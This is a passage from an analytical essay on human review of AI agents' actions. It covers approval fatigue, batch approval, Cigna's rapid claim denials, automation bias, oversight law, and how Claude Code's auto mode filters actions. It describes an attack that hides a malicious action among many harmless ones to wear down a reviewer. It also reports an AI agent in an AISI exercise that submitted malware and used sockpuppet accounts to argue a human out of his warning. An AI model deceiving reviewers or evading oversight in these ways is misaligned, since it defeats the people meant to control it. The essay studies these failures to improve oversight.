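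The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the Greek Courier's reprint of the study. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to a message. Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. They start by checking each action in advance, and later let the agent work and step in when they see a problem.

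This is plausible, and it counts against the idea that experience only makes people careless. But the interruption rate is weak evidence of vigilance. A user who gets no prompts can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if people noticed no more problems. Some interruptions also just add an instruction. In addition, the study compares people with different amounts of experience, and those who were unhappy with the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

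The change of method may be sensible for coding, because a developer can usually undo a bad edit a minute later. It would work badly for an agent that handles accounts, because a clerk who interrupts after a payment has gone out is too late to stop it.

### Trust or fatigue?

A long run of approvals could mean that the reviewer has learned to trust the agent, or that they have stopped reading. The interviews and survey by Salerno and colleagues contain evidence of both. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

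Some interviewees had reasons for checking less, though not necessarily good ones. Two came to trust the agent and paid less attention after it had done well several times, and 31.8% of survey respondents reported doing the same. Others relied on a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage the agent can do.

Other interviewees described something closer to exhaustion. One said approving requests defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another was quite concerned about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that eventually "I stopped caring". A third, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, reported reading nothing at all. Attention can also recover. One interviewee became more cautious after reading horror stories about agents.

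If trust explained the inattention, people would still be careful when the stakes are high, and survey respondents say they are. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was both dangerous and unexpected. The testers were a different group from the survey respondents, and they were working in a test environment, where 82.2% of respondents said they would be more willing to grant permission. The two results are therefore compatible, but the experiment gives little support to the claim that a dangerous request will make people pay attention.

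The survey probably makes people look more careful than they are, because its respondents were volunteers describing their own habits. A third admitted to becoming less careful, and Salerno and colleagues believe the true share is higher.

Even a reviewer who really trusts the agent may do so on the wrong evidence. A clerk who has approved 500 of the agent's payments without a problem has good reason to think it reads invoices correctly. But if none of those payments involved a forged email, the clerk hasn't learned how the agent handles one.

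## Long queues, batch approval and the time a review takes

Even a willing clerk needs time to check the source evidence. In the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 38.6 seconds with the full log on screen and 16.3 seconds with only a short description. The table applies those times to a day in which the accounts agent prepares 400 proposals. The last row uses a figure from the health insurer Cigna.

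| Time per proposal | Time for 400 | Words the clerk could read, at four a second |
|---|---|---|
| 38.6 s | 4.3 hours | About 150 |
| 16.3 s | 1.8 hours | About 65 |
| 1.2 s | 8 minutes | About 5 |

At the slowest of the three speeds, the clerk has time to read a short card and one piece of source evidence, a short email. At 16.3 seconds the clerk can read only the card, and 1.2 seconds is too short even for that. None of the speeds leaves time to phone the supplier. The totals are also optimistic, because they leave out breaks and use medians, and a few slow decisions would raise the average.

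The clerk probably has other work too. If that leaves three hours a day for approvals, a clerk who takes 38.6 seconds per proposal gets through 280 and leaves 120 for the next day. After a week, 600 payments are waiting and suppliers are asking why they haven't been paid. To keep up, the clerk would have to spend no more than 27 seconds on each proposal.

Developers who use coding agents describe the same problem. One told Salerno and colleagues, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests". In their survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

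### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica described an approval step that ran at the fastest of these speeds. Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. For some tests and treatments, software at the insurer Cigna checked the procedure against a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. If there was no match, the software prepared a denial, and a staff doctor signed it together with many others. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

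The system, called PxDx for "procedure to diagnosis", matched codes against a list, and Cigna had adopted it more than a decade earlier. It was not an AI agent, but the work was divided in the same way, with software preparing a decision and a person signing it.

One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. This would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, but almost 1,300 hours, or about eight months of full-time work, at 38.6 seconds per claim.

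The speed also made the denials profitable. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay the claims for inexpensive tests. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected about 17,800 more denials a year and a saving of $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If each had cost $200 to review, the reviews would have cost more than the denials saved.

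One claim Cigna denied was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a physician, had bone pain, and the test confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Appeals would have exposed few errors, since Cigna expected only 5% of patients to file one.

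Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said the process speeds up payments to clinicians and covers a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but don't give another. They say the doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

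The two sides disagree about how long the doctors took, but the check was weak even by Cigna's account. The software had already compared the procedure and diagnosis with the company's list, so a doctor who repeated the comparison would nearly always get the same result, however long it took. The reason to pay for the vitamin D test was in the patient's medical record, which Cigna's lawyers do not list among the things the doctors reviewed.

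As of August 2026, no court had decided whether the reviews were adequate. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the claims for denied benefits but let part of the suit proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). The remaining claims are that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Two named plaintiffs remained when both sides filed the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed schedule, written arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would run until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

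Cigna also measured speed in its ordinary reviews, according to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). Debby Day, a medical director who read patient files closely, says her bosses warned her in late 2020 to work faster or risk being fired. In one file, for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, she noticed that a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. She corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. If a company counts only cleared cases, the time spent catching such a mistake counts against the reviewer.

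### What batch approval removes

Suppose the accounts agent's forty Friday payments arrive as one list, with the forged payment in row 31, a total at the bottom and a single "Approve all" button.

If the forty payments were on separate cards, the clerk would have to decide on each one. The clerk could still approve a payment without checking it, but the new account number would briefly be the only one on the screen, and a payment whose card was never opened would not be made. With the list, one click pays everything, including rows the clerk never looked at. The log then contains forty approvals with the same name and time, so an investigator can't tell which rows the clerk read.

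Separate cards also let the company choose the order in which the clerk reads them. It can put cards with changed account numbers first, while the clerk is fresh. With a list, the clerk may read the first few rows, check the total and stop. The total would still be correct, because the forgery changes only the account number.

If the only choices are to approve or reject the whole list, the clerk also can't refuse a single payment. Suppose the clerk thinks there is a 17% chance that row 31 is forged, for an expected loss of about 3,100, and that a day's delay costs 100 per supplier. Refusing only that payment would cost 100, but refusing all forty would cost 4,000, which is more than the expected loss, so a clerk who weighs the costs correctly approves the whole list, including the possible forgery. A checkbox beside each row is a simple fix, though if the boxes start out ticked, the clerk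 still has to find row 31 and untick it.

Batch approval is reasonable when the clerk is approving a rule, such as allowing payments to accounts the company has paid before. If the payment software has confirmed that 39 of the payments meet that rule, reading them one by one adds little protection against this fraud. The software should then leave row 31 out of the batch.

A clerk could also check a random sample of each batch. This works for common faults. If one payment in ten has the wrong tax code, a sample of 20 will include at least one such error about 88% of the time. But if one payment in 400 is forged, a sample of 20 has only a 5% chance of including it.

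### A model of the reviewer's capacity

If time and attention are limited, sending a person more proposals could let more bad ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, builds a simple model of this. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a bad action, and it depends on n, the number of reviews so far:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

The reviewer stops every bad action until the number of reviews exceeds C, the reviewer's capacity. Each review beyond C lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

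Take a reviewer with a capacity of 25 and a queue of 100 actions, five of them bad and spread evenly.

| Position of the bad action | Chance the reviewer stops it | Chance it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 90% | 10% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 20% | 80% |
| 90 | 20% | 80% |

The last column adds up to 2.2, so on average about 2.2 of the five bad actions get through.

Now suppose software sends the reviewer only 30 of the 100 actions, including four of the five bad ones. The fifth runs without review. If the four are at positions 4, 12, 19 and 27, only the last comes after the reviewer's capacity runs out, and it has a 4% chance of getting through. The expected number of bad actions that run is 1.04, less than half as many as when the reviewer saw everything.

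The improvement depends on how well the software chooses which actions to send for review. Thirty actions picked at random would contain 1.5 bad ones on average, so about 3.5 bad ones would run without review, which is worse than sending all 100. In this example, the software has to find at least three of the five bad actions for the shorter queue to be safer.

Turan also ran the model on 125 actions by coding agents, mostly chosen to be hard to judge. A language model and some fixed rules scored each action for risk, and those above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest threshold sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. With a capacity of 50, the safest threshold sent 72% and let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.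 Turan labelled two-thirds of the actions as dangerous, a far higher share than in a normal day of supplier payments.

No people took part in the simulation, and Turan says that the shape of the curve is assumed. The result depends on the assumption that each extra review makes later ones less reliable. If reliability stayed constant, sending every action for review would always stop the most bad actions. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, but even at the start they fell far short of Turan's fresh reviewer, who stops every bad action. Turan acknowledges that this perfect starting point is optimistic. The model also leaves out recovery, so breaks do not restore a reviewer's reliability.

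Turan intends the framework for cases where people disagree about what counts as risky, and excludes bank fraud. A company usually finds out eventually whether a payment was fraudulent, so it can measure how well its software and its clerks detect fraud. A finance department should measure this before it adopts a capacity of 25 or any other number from the model.

An attacker could also exploit the decline by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, under a cautious policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Under a policy that sends 26%, no attacks succeed until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions, after which some start to get through. A criminal who wanted a forged payment approved could send the company dozens of small, genuine-looking invoices the same morning.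 Agents may also produce the extra volume without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, includes "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines.

### AI-written code that nobody commented on

Software projects offer some evidence of how people review AI-prepared work outside experiments. A developer proposes a change as a pull request, and someone with permission to merge it into the project decides whether to do so. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests by people, by people working with AI agents, and by bot accounts in the same projects over the same period. The table combines the paper's figures for contributors with different amounts of experience.

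| Who submitted the change | Share merged | Merged changes with no outside comment or review | Comments per merged change | Average time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 83% | 20% | 2.8 | 3.1 days |
| A person working with an AI agent | 81% | 79% | 0.3 | 0.4 days |
| A bot account | 55% | 2% | 3.3 | 2.4 days |

Changes that people made with AI were merged much faster, usually without comments from anyone else. Newcomers' changes made with AI got the least discussion, although newcomers working without AI got the most reviews.

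The average number of AI-assisted changes per month was still low, so long queues are not an obvious explanation. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used AI mainly for easy tasks, which need less discussion. Some reviewers may also have read the code and said nothing, and some contributors may have merged their own work. The study did not measure whether the unreviewed changes contained more faults.

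The bot accounts are the exception. Almost all of their changes got comments, and nearly half were rejected, so developers do examine AI-written code when it arrives under a bot's name. Perhaps reviewers who see a person's name on a change assume that this person has already checked it. If so, they could make the same assumption about a payment that an agent prepared and a colleague forwarded.

AI-written code often gets no human review, but it can take more work to review when a person does look at it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were reviewed slightly more often than people's in the same projects, but often only by other agents. A person took part in 42% of the reviews of agents' pull requests, compared with 47% for people's. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent. *Who Pays the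 Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

### Hiring more reviewers

The obvious remedy for a long queue is to hire more people. In Turan's model, one reviewer with a capacity of 25 proposals would miss about 71% of the bad ones in a queue of 400, while sixteen such reviewers would miss none. At 38.6 seconds per proposal, the reading would still take 4.3 hours in total, or about 16 minutes per person.

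This could be affordable for supplier payments. At 40 an hour, those 4.3 hours cost 172 a day, so stopping one forged payment of 18,400 would pay for 107 working days. Finding sixteen people who know what a changed account might mean, and training them, is harder. Hiring also takes months, while a company can double its agent's workload in a day.

The cost of review is harder to justify when each item is small and reviewers are expensive. Alan Muney, who led the team that created PxDx, told ProPublica that manual review of every denial would require many more medical directors. If a patient's file took ten minutes to read, 300,000 files in two months would take 50,000 hours, the full-time work of about 150 doctors. Cigna would have paid for those doctors, while patients got the bill when a denial was wrong.

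A company could instead have two clerks review each payment. If each independently stops 80% of forgeries, only 4% get past both. But each may check less carefully because the other is there. If both drop to 50%, 25% of forgeries get through, more than the 20% one careful clerk would miss. They may also make the same mistakes. Two clerks who see the same uninformative card will both approve it, and in the vitamin D case a second Cigna doctor repeated the first one's mistake.

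Giving each payment to one named clerk avoids this problem but makes patterns across payments harder to notice. If a criminal sends new bank details for six suppliers in one morning, a clerk who reviewed all six might notice, but with sixteen clerks, each would probably see no more than one or two. The software would have to look for such patterns across all the queues.

It may be cheaper to use the existing clerk's time differently. If four of the day's 400 payments go to changed accounts, a ten-minute call about each of the four takes 40 minutes, less than half the time the clerk would need to glance at all 400.

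## Whether the reviewer is able and allowed to refuse

Even a clerk with time to phone the supplier might not do it. The agent has already recommended the payment, and people tend to go along with a recommendation that looks competent. A clerk who holds up the payment may also have to explain to a director why the supplier hasn't been paid.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it the way one would check other evidence. Unlike habituation, it doesn't require hundreds of repetitions, so it can affect how a clerk reviews even the first proposal.

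People who use agents for expert work usually assume that they still make the important decisions, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment caused. Each worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advice service raised the farms' productivity, then recommend either extending the service to all farms or ending it.

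The analysis included four decisions, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

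Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because the coin flip that set the agent's side was unrelated to participants' preferences. So they chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

Many participants may have had no opinion to give up. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference first, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But participants who had already taken a side also switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

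The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, and was not statistically significant. The four earlier decisions mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's assigned sides on those decisions alone were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Similarly, by the time the clerk sees a payment, the agent has already decided to trust the email about the new bank account. A clerk who considers only whether to pay the invoice never reviews that decision.

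When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A clerk's written reason for approving a payment is therefore weak evidence of independent judgement, because the clerk may be repeating the agent's argument.

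The trial has several limits. It used one task with synthetic data, the participants were new to the subject of farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. They also instructed the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent might do less forcefully. Ordinary agents also have preferences, though. Without an assigned side, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

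Most importantly for approvals, neither option in the trial was wrong. The trial measured deference, which can be reasonable when the assistant is capable and the call is close. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, supports this. It reports that 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. It is also reasonable for the clerk to follow an agent that is usually right, but this stops being reasonable when a forged email arrives.

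### When the machine is wrong

Studies of tasks with known correct answers show that professionals follow machines into errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two such studies. In one, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer. In the other, flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and they cross-checked less when the automation was present.

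Expertise does not reliably prevent this. In a study of 50 professional mammography readers, reported by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, the six most skilled detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. According to DHInsights, doctors in other experiments seemed no better than lay people at noticing an AI system's classification errors, even when patients recovered just as often without the treatment. In Anthropic's trial, neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence, although a modest effect would have been hard to detect with 50 participants.

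Experts may also be less aware that a suggested figure influences them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave property listings with manipulated prices to students and to estate agents with seven to nine years' experience on average. The listed price affected both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

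Reviewers still need enough expertise to recognise a warning sign. Teaching them to distrust the machine in general would not replace that expertise, because people also reject good advice. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Giving the radiologists the tool's predictions did not improve their average performance, partly because they often overrode predictions the tool was confident about. Payment reviewers who distrusted the machine in general would delay genuine payments as well as forged ones.

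### Skills that fade

A clerk who prepares payments gets to know the suppliers by typing their account numbers, speaking to the people who send the invoices and seeing what a genuine change of bank looks like. When an agent takes over the preparation, the clerk gradually loses the knowledge needed to check the agent's work, and a new clerk may never acquire it.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. In a 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, summarizing it as "Oversight degrades the overseer." They add that if a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent can learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries would make later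 reviews even less careful.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, often while a multi-step plan is still running. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how much skill reviewers lose. The paper's evidence includes developers' self-reports and a study of brain activity in people writing essays, neither of which measures whether a finance clerk gets worse at spotting fraud.

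*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) describes how an experiment could measure it by comparing people who have different histories with an algorithm. The table applies this method to clerks and forged payments, using invented figures.

| Over the past year | Today | Forgeries stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without the agent | Works without it | 70% |
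| Worked without the agent | Works with it for the first time | 75% |
| Worked with the agent | Works with it | 60% |
| Worked with the agent | Works without it | 50% |

Four comparisons follow from these rows:

- The immediate effect is what the agent does for a clerk on first use: 75 − 70 = +5 points.
- The habituation effect is what a year of use changes while the agent is still there: 60 − 75 = −15.
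- The global effect is the sum of those two, and compares a company that always uses the agent with one that never does: 60 − 70 = −10.
- The skilling effect is what remains when the agent is taken away: 50 − 70 = −20.

A company that tested this agent for a day would find a five-point improvement and might buy it. The loss would appear only later, and the company would discover the last figure only if the agent broke down or the company had some clerks work without it. Most experiments would miss this too. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, and only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated use.

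### What a refusal costs the reviewer

Even if the clerk has kept these skills and thinks the new account looks odd, whether they refuse depends partly on what happens to people who do.

The most obvious obstacle to refusing is a speed target, like the one given to the Cigna doctor whose bosses told her to work faster or risk dismissal. Even without a target, the clerk's incentives can differ from the company's. If the clerk believes that one in 100 payments like this is forged, the company's expected loss from paying is 184, well above the cost of a ten-minute call. But the clerk will get a complaint 99 times out of 100 for holding up such a payment, and blame for a fraud once in 100 for approving it. A clerk who thinks only of their own position will refuse if being blamed for a fraud is more than 99 times as bad as a complaint. If managers blame the criminal for the fraud and the clerk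 for the delay, it won't be that bad, and the clerk will approve the payment.

The approval form itself can make refusing harder. The UK Home Office has used a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases officials should pursue. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, which The Guardian reported on in November 2024, indicated that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it. The Home Office has said that a person reviews every recommendation, but this requirement would still make rejecting one more work than accepting it.

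In the accounts department, if a refusal takes five minutes to write up and an approval takes one click, a clerk with doubts about ten payments a day can save 50 minutes by approving them all. The log would also contain a reason for every refused payment but none for the approval of the forged one, where an investigator would need it most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists requiring reviewers to give a reason when they agree among the known remedies. Anthropic's trial suggests that many of those reasons would repeat the agent's.

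Finally, the reviewer may benefit from approving. A purchasing manager who needs a supplier's next delivery by Monday is a poor choice to judge whether Friday's payment to that supplier looks suspicious, even if they know the supplier well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an agent's output oversee it. This is easy to arrange in a finance department with several clerks, but much harder for someone who uses an agent alone.

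### What counts as human involvement in law

Several laws distinguish between a decision that a person really makes and one that a person merely signs. Four of them use different tests.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. The article doesn't define "solely". Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if a person's involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

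In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article's reach in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The article can therefore apply even when a person gives the final answer, because an automated step may already have determined it.

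The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The new rules allow most such decisions if people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene. They keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says in its AI guidance that reviewers should be active, consider all the available data, weigh up the recommendation, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

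California's privacy regulations contain the most compact definition of human involvement. A person must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, review and analyze that output together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business must follow the rules on automated decisions, which include giving notice and, in many cases, a way to opt out. Businesses that already use this technology for significant decisions, such as those about loans, housing or jobs, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

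Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems in listed high-risk uses to design them so that people can oversee them. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, intervene, and override or disregard what the system produces. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

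| Condition | GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | UK, with the regulator's guidance | California | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | All relevant data | All available data and other factors | The output and any other relevant information | Enough to interpret the output correctly |
| Time and attention | More than a token gesture | Active review | Actual review and analysis | Awareness of automation bias |
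| Competence | Required | Required | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Required, with training |
| Authority | To change the decision | To go against the recommendation | To make or change the decision | To disregard, override or stop the system |
| If the condition is not met | The decision may count as solely automated | The decision may count as solely automated | The rules on automated decisions apply | The provider or user may be in breach |

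None of these laws would normally govern the payment of 18,400. The two data protection laws and California's regulations protect individuals, and the supplier is a company. The AI Act's high-risk list does not include paying invoices. These laws would matter if the company making the payment used a similar agent to prepare decisions about individuals, such as whom to hire or lend to.

The tests are still useful for judging the clerk's approval. With the original card, "Pay supplier 18,400, matches purchase order", the clerk fails the EU guidelines and the UK guidance because the clerk has not considered the supplier file and the email, which are relevant data. The clerk also fails the second part of California's test, despite having a Refuse button and knowing how to use it. Under the AI Act, the design would be the first thing at fault, since the card gives the clerk no way to find out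 where the account number came from. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, if the clerk pays whatever the agent prepares, the agent arguably made the decision when it relied on the email.

If the clerk instead had a card with both account numbers and the email, and ten minutes to phone the supplier, the approval could pass all four tests. It could still fail in practice if the clerk has formal authority to refuse but knows that the director will be furious. The words "authority to change the decision" can cover both situations, so a court or regulator would have to look at what happened to people who refused.

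None of the laws sets a minimum review time or a maximum rate of unsafe approvals, and this is the greatest weakness they share. A clerk could have the training, the evidence and the authority, look at everything on the screen, and still approve most forgeries. Mitchell and colleagues make the related criticism that governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

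The tests also create different incentives. The AI Act makes human oversight a duty. Under the other three, enough human involvement takes a decision outside some or all of the rules on automated decisions. A company that wants to avoid those rules therefore has an incentive to add a reviewer and to keep the reviews quick.

### Do oversight rules make things worse?

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and made two objections. The first is that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. For example, in an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts, participants read a defendant's file before deciding, and some also saw an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their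 decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them.

Green's second objection is that if human oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it gives officials a reason to adopt an algorithm they should have rejected. They can answer complaints about its errors by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works.

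*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, even though they may have had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

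In the forged payment case, the log shows the clerk's name beside "Approved", with the time. It doesn't show which manager chose the bare card or which one doubled the agent's workload without hiring anyone. Investigators who start with the log will probably reach the clerk first and may stop there.

There is still a good case for having a named person. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* warns of a "responsibility gap", in which heavy reliance on AI leaves no clear human responsible for errors, biased results or fabricated information. If nobody has to answer for the payment, the supplier has nobody to complain to and nobody inside the company has much reason to improve the process. An agent can't lose its job or be embarrassed by having to apologise, whereas a person who will have to defend a decision has some reason to look at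 it properly.

Elish objects to blaming people for things they couldn't control, and a company can meet that objection by assigning responsibility according to control. If the clerk had the old account number on the screen and time to phone but didn't call, the clerk should answer for that. If the clerk had only the bare card and 400 payments to get through, the finance director who set up the process should answer for the loss. The company would have to record what the card showed, how many payments were waiting and who decided both, as well as the clerk's click.

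This answers less of Green's argument. Accepting responsibility for a bad process doesn't fix it, and the finance director may have sincerely believed that the clerk would catch the forgeries. Green is right that the evidence should come first. A company that hasn't measured how often its clerks stop bad payments should not count their approval as a safeguard when it decides how much to let the agent do.

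### A refusal that worked

In July 2026, an AI agent proposed a malicious change to a real open-source program during a cybersecurity exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The exercise had internet access, and some of the models' safety filters were turned off. Despite pressure to let the change through, a human maintainer "caught and refused to approve the malicious code" (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

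A Reuters interview (2026) describes what happened before the refusal. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to. He found the proposed change to a network scanner called myNetwork and posted a warning that it contained hidden malware. Two other accounts, both belonging to the agent, replied with detailed arguments that he was mistaken.

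Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He then checked his suspicion with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which confirmed it, and stood by his warning. The program's creator eventually agreed and rejected the change "for security reasons". AISI also mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

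The conditions were better than those of most approvals. The reviewers could look at the code itself rather than rely on its author's description. Demir had time, some relevant training and nothing to gain from seeing the change accepted. The creator had the authority to refuse, and refusing worked because the change could not enter the project without approval. When Demir began to doubt himself, he went back to the evidence with help from something other than the proposal's author. The clerk's equivalent would be to phone the supplier after a second, more insistent email instead of replying to it.

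Luck also played a part, since Demir was not the project's appointed reviewer. Reuters could not reach the creator to ask whether the change would have been rejected without Demir's warning. We also can't tell from one success how often reviewers would refuse such a change.

AISI is cautious about it for similar reasons. It credits human judgement and ordinary security practice with preventing the worst outcomes, but says that several cases were close and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" that would reliably stop a more capable agent. The institute is now restricting internet access in these exercises and building monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

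## Automated reviewers in place of people

A monitoring system that can block an agent's actions as they happen can also approve them in place of a person. Unlike a human reviewer, it doesn't get tired by the five-hundredth payment or feel pressure to please a director.

Two widely used examples are Claude Code's auto mode and Auto-review, its equivalent in OpenAI's Codex. According to *Permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode on every plan. Developers who keep the default settings therefore no longer approve most actions themselves.

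### How auto mode decides

Fixed rules settle most tool calls before they reach the automated reviewer. Calls that only read or search files run immediately because they can't change anything. So do most edits inside the project folder, which a developer can usually reverse. The user's own rules still apply, although auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command.

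Most of what remains goes to a fast filter, a language model that answers only yes or no on whether to block the action. Anthropic instructs it to block when in doubt. If the filter allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer. Most actions pass the filter, so few need this slower, more expensive check.

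After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason with an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

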